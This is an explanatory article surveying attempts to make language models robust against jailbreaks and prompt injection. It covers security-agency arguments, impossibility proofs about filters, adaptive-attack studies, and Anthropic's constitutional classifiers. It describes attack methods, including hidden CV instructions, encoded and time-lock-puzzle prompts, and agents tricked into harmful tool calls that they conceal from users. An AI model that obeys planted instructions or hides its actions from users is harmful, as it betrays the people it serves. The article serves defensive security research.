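# Can language models be made robust against jailbreaks and prompt injection?

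## What the two attacks are, and the arguments that they cannot be fully stopped

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragment of a word is likely to come next and adding it. Companies train these models to follow instructions but refuse some of them. They then build the models into chatbots, customer-service assistants, and agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a programmer's command line. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are the two main ways of turning a model's instruction-following against the people who set it up or use it.

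A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a school sets up a homework tutor that explains methods but refuses to give finished answers, and a pupil gets the answers anyway by presenting the exercise as part of a story. The pupil is the attacker, and the model acts against the school's wishes. In serious cases, such as help with a weapon, the harm falls on third parties.

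In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and a model follows them against its user's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The victim is the user, and the attacker has no direct access to the recruiter's system. Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, coined the name. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, passed on examples in which a model told to translate a passage into French instead obeyed a command inside the passage.

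People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Willison calls it a common mistake to confuse moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, with security, which keeps an attacker from making the model leak private data or misuse a tool.

Both attacks exploit the fact that a model's input is a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. The product joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into this sequence, with special markers between them, and training teaches the model to give the developer's part more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. Willison (2026) recounts research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which found that models rely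 more on the style of a passage than on the markers around it. A model could therefore treat a user's text as its own private reasoning if the text imitated the style of that reasoning. When the researchers reworded such attacks to remove the style but keep the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Developers therefore can't rely on the markers, although rewording stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded.

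### Three meanings of "robust"

Whether anyone can stop these attacks depends on what counts as stopping them. Under the worst-case standard, which is the strictest, a system is robust only if no attack ever succeeds. Under the deterrence standard, it is robust if a working attack takes more money, skill, time or risk of getting caught than attackers will accept. Manufacturers rate safes in this way, by the minutes a burglar with tools would need to open them. The damage standard measures how much harm a successful attack does, regardless of how often attacks succeed. An assistant that can only read and summarise one public web page may obey every instruction hidden there and still do nothing worse than write a bad summary.

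The damage standard suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks because an agent's owner can limit what the agent is able to do. The harm from a jailbreak is usually the answer itself, which no software can take back once the user has read it.

Much of the case for the worst-case standard rests on a simple calculation. Suppose a defence blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The probability that 150 attempts all fail is 0.99^150, or about 22%, so the attacker has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded by the 69th attempt, or by the 14th if the defence blocks 95%. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1% over 150 attempts, the defence could let through no more than about one attempt in 15,000.

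Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker's chance of success could be higher or lower than 78%. When attacks succeed 1% of the time on average, every attempt may have the same small chance, because models choose their words partly at random. Or the defence may always stop 99 kinds of attack and never stop the hundredth. In that case, someone who rewords a blocked idea 150 times gets nowhere, while someone who has the working idea needs one try. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their chances rise as they go, and they share what works. Providers, however, can watch for repeated failures and close accounts. David C thinks an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and that failed tool calls can reveal the early stages. The 78% illustrates how quickly small chances add up over many attempts, and is not an estimate for a real product.

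### Willison's case against partial defences

Willison has argued since 2022 that partial defences against prompt injection are not good enough. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack, and his argument starts there. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting the user's text into the middle of a command, so a user who types SQL instead of a name can read or delete the whole database. Parameterized queries prevent this completely. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the user's text separately, and the database fills the blank without treating the text as a command.

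Willison first hoped that model makers would offer the same thing, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. The analogy with databases fails because a database query language has a grammar that separates commands from values, and ordinary English does not. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) quotes a fellow programmer who argued that the older fixes correct syntax errors, and a prompt injection contains no error to correct. Willison added that no amount of testing could make him certain that a defence worked, and that he would have to start again with every new version of a model.

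In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, a September 2022 post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison objects to the obvious remedy of having another model inspect the incoming text or the reply. He argues that the inspecting model reads the same hostile text, so the attacker can target it too. A filter strict enough to work would also block innocent writing about prompt injection, so a translation service that used one could not translate his own blog. And because the inspecting model is another black box, nobody can check that it has fixed the vulnerability.

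Many companies would accept an inspector that occasionally blocks an innocent article. It is a more serious objection that the inspector can be fooled too, but an attacker must now fool two models with one text, which is usually harder than fooling one. The inspector still offers no guarantee, and how much that matters depends on what failure rate is acceptable.

Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, repeats his rule that 99% is a failing grade in application security. He was responding to an Economist article that proposed AI engineers imitate the Victorians, who overbuilt their bridges because they could not trust their iron. Willison replies that an attacker, unlike traffic on a bridge, will seek out and find the 1% of cases where a defense fails. To the objection that no security fix works every time, he answers that parameterized queries do. If he misapplies one and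 somebody reports it, he can fix the mistake and return to 100%.

He applies the rule to systems where an attacker could steal or break something. In 2022 he allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications, and that injection hardly matters when a malicious user merely gets a strange answer in private. Even for the systems he is concerned about, the comparison with SQL makes ordinary software seem slightly more secure than it is. Passwords and spam filters have never met the worst-case standard, but people rely on them because they make most attacks impractical.

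Newer models have made Willison somewhat less skeptical. In March 2026 he was still "unconvinced" by protections that rely on AI. In June he wrote about a public challenge in which some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All the attempts failed. He called the result surprising and granted that the AI labs' training does seem to make these attacks much harder, but he still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts had been independent, they would put the true success rate below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. That bound would not apply to an attacker with a better method than the volunteers'.

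The next test of Willison's view came in August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a separate model approves or blocks the agent's actions, the default on most plans for its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts, commissioned from an outside firm, had succeeded against its newest models with auto mode running. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but asked for more independent confirmation. Some caution is justified, because zero successes in 720 independent tries are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, 150 further tries would succeed at least once 46% of the time. The 720 attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, so they were not fully independent.

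Less than three weeks later, Willison reported an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. He then accepted a reader's correction that this was not strictly prompt injection, because the model never obeyed planted instructions. He nonetheless agreed with Rehberger that an agent which might attract an attacker should run in a sandbox, an enclosure that ordinary software enforces. He concedes real progress by the cost standard, but for anything valuable he still trusts only limits on the damage an attack can do.

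### The view from the security agencies

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison leads experienced security staff to expect a complete fix. He argues that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers train models to favour instructions over data, mark which passages are data, and try to detect injections, but these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

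David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix the classic kind, but he thinks they cannot fix this one. He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model can reach, and to constrain the model's actions with ordinary software. He also advises them to distrust lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can rephrase endlessly, and any vendor who promises to "stop" injection. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may be a poor use for a language model. He worries that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few had protection. It took a decade of breaches to bring safer defaults.

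The post claims only a "good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. The premise about tokens supports this claim because it rules out any guarantee of correct behaviour. But it can't be used to estimate how often a well-trained model will go wrong, which we must know to apply the cost standard.

Practitioners were still making the architectural argument in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP. Fogel called prompt injection unsolved for the same reason and urged companies to constrain what a hijacked agent can do. He also warned that such constraints can fail. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands had made the attacker's work easier because it already included the commands the agent needed.

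### Two sets of proofs about filters

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove mathematically that defenses against these attacks have limits. Both study filters, which are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs or outputs.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that if users can have a model encode its output, a consistent filter must either forbid every text or permit every text. The argument covers all texts up to some length. It assumes that the model can carry out any rule for rewriting text that the user describes, and that the user can reverse the rule but the filter does not know it. It also assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden in coded form if the recipient can decode it, since the information is the same. If the filter permits a soup recipe but forbids some other text, some reversible rule turns the forbidden text into exactly that recipe.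 The recipe might therefore be the forbidden text in code, so the filter ought to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

The proof is short because it requires the filter to judge with certainty, from the output alone, whatever encoding the user has in mind. In practice, the user has to explain the encoding to the model in a prompt, which the provider can also inspect. An attacker also usually doesn't know which outputs the filter permits, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, and so would fall back on a general-purpose cipher. Their theorem does not cover input filters. For those, they rely on Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, any nontrivial question about what the program computes, including whether it is malicious. They concede that this does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite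 memory.

Their other argument is that a user can ask for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations, each part harmless in itself, and assemble them afterwards. Their example is a malicious program whose individual functions all have ordinary uses. A filter that checks one exchange at a time cannot catch this, however accurate it is. But the user must know how to divide the task and put the parts back together, and someone who knows that has less to gain from the model. Both arguments therefore show that filters cannot meet the worst-case standard, but leave open whether they can meet the cost standard.

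In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove a result about input filters that run much faster than the model they guard. Most commercial filters are like this, because a large filter adds delay and expense. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes much longer to solve than to set. The setter multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a number r, and asks for r^(2^t) mod n, which is the remainder when r is squared t times in succession and the result is divided by n.

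A small example has n = 55, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts from 2 and squares ten times modulo 55, getting 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The setter knows that 55 is 5 × 11, and so can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder on division by (5 - 1) × (11 - 1) = 40. That remainder is 24, and 2^24 modulo 55 is also 16. If t is a billion, the setter's exponent is still below 40, but the solver must do a billion squarings one after another, however many machines are available. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from n.

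In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found only by solving the puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A text generator uses random digits to choose its words, so the attacker gives it these digits instead, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

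The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It also requires a model that performs this strange routine. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues conceded that such a model is "contrived". In the 2026 version they reply that an outside auditor's filter would have to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. The logic is right, but we can learn little from it about any particular commercial model. Their experiments bring the argument somewhat closer to practice. One small filter let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in plain form, and between 66% and 88% once the researchers had encoded them. However, a jailbreak must also get the model to comply, and for a leading commercial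 model they give only two worked examples.

A companion theorem applies to output filters and holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But it measures harm by long-run consequences that may take far longer to compute than the model or the filter can run. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Much of what developers most want to block is probably closer to this easy case.

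Attacks on the model in the proof take little effort, so a fast input filter for that model fails both the worst-case standard and the cost standard. Whether such a filter also fails the cost standard for real models remains open. The theorems do not cover a model's own trained refusals, classifiers that read its internal activations, or limits on what an agent may do, so they do not settle whether defenses can meet the damage standard.

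### What the forecasters are forecasting

Predictions about the problem disagree partly because they use different standards. Ye, whose team presented its findings at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, told MIT Technology Review that there is "a real probability" of the problem being "fundamentally unsolvable" (quoted by Slashdot). He was talking about full security, the worst-case standard. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in mid-2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" on Claude Code. Her standard was the average human reviewer, who also approves dangerous commands, so she and Ye could both be right.

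Willison predicted that coding agents would have a disaster in 2026 like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which followed years of people growing used to a known risk. In May he wrote that it had not yet happened, and in August that he very much hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year. His forecast is about damage, so it could fail even if every model remains open to attack, as long as owners restrict their agents or serious attackers stay away. It could also come true even as attacks succeed less often, because more people are giving agents access to more of what they own.

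## Experiments that attack published defences and current models

For about a decade, researchers have tried to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, with tiny changes to the pixels. Even this narrow problem remains largely unsolved, according to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues. New defences regularly failed against adaptive attacks, which an attacker repeatedly revises to beat a particular defence. Models did gain real protection when developers computed fresh attacks against them throughout training and taught them to resist, but only against the kind of attack used. Attacks on text are harder to automate. An attacker can calculate which way to adjust a pixel, but a word can't change by a small amount, and no formula measures whether an answer is harmful. A defence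 for a language model can therefore look strong only because the automated attacks on it are weak.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Three defences add instructions or markers to the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four screen text with a separate detector, and two use a secret test that an injection should disrupt. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

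The researchers searched for attacks in four ways. One method used gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the model's output. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for each success. A third kept the best attacks so far and had a language model propose variations on them. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they expected to work best.

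Many of the injection tests ran on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which an agent handles email, banking, travel and team chat. Spotlighting, a defence that uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted, let through about 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. PIGuard did best among the detectors, but the adaptive search still succeeded against it 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector could hardly have blocked them without also blocking a lot of harmless text, as Willison had warned.

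Keeping the defence's design secret helped only a little. A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time once the attacker had read the design.

On a subset of cases that both humans and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the humans in all of them. But the human result combines attempts by many people, so it doesn't show that a typical human attacker would do better than the search.

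Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results show that all 12 defences fail the worst-case standard, but are weaker evidence about the cost standard. The 12 did not include strict software limits on an agent's tools or Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which guard its commercial models against jailbreaks.

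### The case of Circuit Breakers

Circuit Breakers, one of the 12, had seemed especially promising because it did not depend on foreseeing particular attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a jailbreak can take endless forms, but the model must pass through some recognisable internal state to write the harmful answer. Training that disrupts that state should therefore work whatever form the jailbreak takes.

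The method starts with two copies of a model, one frozen and one trainable. Both process the same text, and at each step they compute a representation, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The frozen copy's representation is h and the trainable copy's is h′. On harmful text, the training penalty is max(0, cos(h, h′)), where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The trainable copy therefore learns to represent harmful text in a way unrelated to the original. On ordinary text and proper refusals, the penalty is the distance ‖h − h′‖, which preserves the model's normal behaviour. The first penalty has all the weight at the start of training, and the two have equal weight by the end. If the finished model begins a harmful answer, its output should turn into a refusal or nonsense.

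On Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, this defence cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests. The model's score on a test of general conversation fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for an attack on the input embeddings, the numbers into which a model converts each token. The attack needed only a few simple changes to an existing method. Zou and colleagues had recorded 9.6% with an attack of this type. Someone typing into a chat window can't alter the embeddings directly, and Schwinn acknowledged that his result might not carry over to realistic jailbreaks. But Nasr and colleagues then reached 100% with ordinary text, which their attacking model had found by reinforcement learning. Perhaps a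 model can write a harmful answer from internal states that the training examples never covered.

### Progress in newer models

Most of the 12 defences were research prototypes. Large developers have had better results training their own models to resist prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, held one on prompt injection in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user in its final reply. The rules otherwise favoured attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger.

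Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attack that beats the most resistant model thus has a good chance of working on the others, but one that beats a weak model is much less likely to work on a strong one.

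*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks transferred from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is a large improvement, but people wrote these attacks against older models, so they are a static test of newer ones. Gray Swan also gave each developer the attacks on its own models, so developers may have trained later models on similar attacks.

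Developers' own reports, known as system cards, mostly describe improved resistance to injection. Anthropic stated in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic counted resistance to injection among the largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8. But in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers read the Mythos 5 card as evidence that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections. The two readings can both be right, because Mythos 5 set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on the coding and computer-use safety tests in the same card.

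Older automated attacks have also become much less effective. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted two well-known jailbreak methods to 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal. The first uses gradients to choose strings of tokens, usually gibberish. In the second, an attacking model rewrites its injection based on the target's replies. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the gradient method succeeded 24% of the time and the rewriting method 45%. On GPT-5, the rewriting method succeeded less than 5% of the time, and gibberish that had worked on small models succeeded less than 1% of the time. Random guesses did about as well as gradients, which fits the view that gradients help less in attacks on text than in attacks on images.

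OpenAI has gone furthest in applying the lesson from image classifiers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models together. The attacker could change only material that a real outsider might control, such as one search result, but it could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final one. The attacker earned a reward if the injection worked, and the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders learned to resist one trick, the attacker had to find another. In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained this way were more robust than defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn. The full run used about as much computing power as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a recent commercial model.

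OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 then succeeded, and none of the human attacks from the contest did. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of injections that imitated the model's private reasoning, the weakness Ye's team had studied, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On some harder tests that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted only slightly more than 50% of attacks.

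These are the most encouraging results for trained defences, but the 4% figure comes from the same attacker that helped to train the model, so the protection could be narrower than it looks, as with images. The human attacks are a more independent check, although they were written for earlier models. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations.

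### When the attacker improves too

Hofer and colleagues found one sign that a better attacker could undo some of this progress. When they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacking model, the success rate of reusable injections against GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7%. In a November 2026 Google DeepMind study, Kurakin and colleagues investigated this much further.

The study used 100 scenarios, each with tools for two unrelated purposes. In one, an agent books a tutoring session, and the planted text tries to make it enter some readings in a health tracker. The attacker's goals were deliberately harmless, so that the study tested only whether a model can tell a planted instruction from the user's. A model might reject an order to steal a password simply because it recognises theft. Harmless goals still matter for security, since an attacker may be able to chain harmless steps together,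 as Glukhov and colleagues warned. An attack succeeded only if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the right values, which ordinary software could check.

The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test up to 20 injections on the defending model, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario. The agents shared notes, saw a ranking of the best attempts, and started with a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the external defences that normally surround Gemini, so they tested the model alone. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

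| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
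| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon seemed able to resist every attack until the attacker was a model as capable as itself. In a further set of runs, which added three open-weight models as attackers, it resisted at least 96.7% of the time against every attacker except itself. The attacks were still breaking new scenarios when the query budget ended. The first 150 queries broke 13 scenarios, and the remaining 170 broke another 21.

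Attackers succeed even more often when they learn from one victim to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 34% of scenarios when the library of strategies stayed fixed. Resistance fell to 5% when the swarm began with an empty library and added each new success to it.

Stronger models tend to be better at both defence and attack. When each Gemini model defended against a copy of itself, resistance at 150 queries was 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%, from Gemini 3.6 Flash up to Argon. On these figures, defence has improved more than attack, at least within this family and at 150 queries. The danger is greatest when the attacker has the stronger model, which may happen if a company runs its agent on an older or cheaper model while the attacker uses the newest.

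But general ability alone does not make a model resistant. The three open-weight models do well on ordinary benchmarks, yet attacks on them still succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between scientific ability and resistance among the models in the Gray Swan contest, and thought a developer's training methods mattered more. General ability may do more for skill at attacking. Argon was better than the weaker attackers at making the planted action look like a necessary step in the user's task, and Kurakin and colleagues suspect that this skill goes with general ability at hacking. Argon leads on both injection and hacking, but the other attackers fit the pattern poorly. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a hacking test and was no better at injection than Kimi K3, which scored 32%.

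Real products should do better than the models in the table, because they have external defences and because models may be more likely to resist harmful requests. In a smaller test with malicious goals and Google's external defences on, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the table. But the swarm had only 25 queries per scenario, so it's hard to know how much the defences helped.

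An attacker who tried 320 injections on a stranger's agent would probably be noticed, but may be able to practise on a copy first. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

### What attack success rates measure

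The attack success rate against a single model can vary widely with the number of tries the attacker gets. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran 21 scenarios in which an attacking model could revise its approach for 15 rounds. The success rate was 0% to 1% in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15 rounds.

Static tests are still common. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) presented a training method in October 2026 that cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% for one open-weight model. The method also addresses a real problem, because models trained to resist injection sometimes refuse legitimate steps in a task. But Dhouib and colleagues state that they considered only attacks chosen without regard to the defended model, and Meta SecAlign also scored near 1% before somebody adapted an attack to it. Static tests are easy to run and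 repeat, and a defence that fails one is certainly weak, but passing is much less informative.

Researchers also differ in whether they report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt does. In the Gray Swan contest, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Against GPT-5, the best method that Hofer and colleagues tried worked 4.7% of the time but broke 30% of the task combinations at least once. The lower figures are relevant to an attacker with one chance, and the higher ones to an attacker who can keep trying. Developers don't always publish both. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had reported how the success rate grew between 1 and 200 attempts. It also cited an outside test of GPT-5.2 in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline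 and 78.5% in longer conversations.

Average scores can also hide weaknesses that matter when choosing a model for a particular job. Jain and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about equally resistant overall, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues warn that such graders may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and that an attack can fool the grader along with the target. They add that a defence built on a model similar to the grader will make the same mistakes and so score too well. Hofer and colleagues measured the errors of one grader, GPT-5-mini, by checking whether the agent had actually sent the email or moved the money. The grader caught every real success, but only 52% of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B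 were real, and only 29% on GPT-5. They used the grader only to guide the search for attacks, so these errors don't affect their published success rates. Jailbreak figures deserve wider margins of error, because researchers can rarely make such a check and somebody must instead judge whether a text would really help a person do harm.

Nasr and colleagues point out that a failed attack does not prove that a defence is safe, and this would be true even with perfect grading. For example, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 87% when only the attacker changed, with the same scenarios and number of queries. A failed attack does show that an attacker with a certain skill, access and budget did not get through. That is useful evidence for the cost standard, because if the best attacker available fails with more tries than a criminal could afford, most criminals will probably fail too, at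 least until a better attacking model comes out. A single successful attack shows that the defence fails in the worst case, but we can't tell whether the defence would deter anyone unless the researchers also report what the attack cost.

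## Jailbreak safeguards in use, from bug bounties to the Fable 5 suspension

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to break its product, give some idea of how much effort a jailbreak takes. Anthropic has run several on its constitutional classifiers, separate models that watch a conversation and block harmful exchanges. It designed the first classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

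### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude writes many example prompts and answers of each kind, translates them into other languages, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on the examples, one to screen what the user sends and the other what the model writes. It adds harmless queries so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.

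In the first bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a more practical version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. It cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computing cost and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

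For a tougher test than those static prompts, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025 and try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, and then four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that only one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline, because they had to feed the model parts of an answer.

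The contest was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could patch them in a deployed system. But the prize for a universal jailbreak was $20,000, and a government or a well-funded terrorist group could spend far more.

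### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, and the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer, and the output classifier could not recognise it as harmful without seeing the prompt. The researchers replaced both classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together. Attackers then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

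To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a much simpler check, called a probe, in front of it. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe joins these lists into one long list x and computes a score z = w·x + b, where the weights w and constant b are learned in training. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so a score of 0 means even odds. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, the researchers estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

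Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently, so ordinary training would push the probe to treat the innocent opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier. This classifier is built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and reads both sides of the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system blocks the exchange if the result is above its limit. For example, if the probe gives 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of harm, and the classifier gives −1, or 27%, the final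 score is 1.2, or 77%. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe can also raise many false alarms without much harm, since an alarm only sends the exchange to the second classifier.

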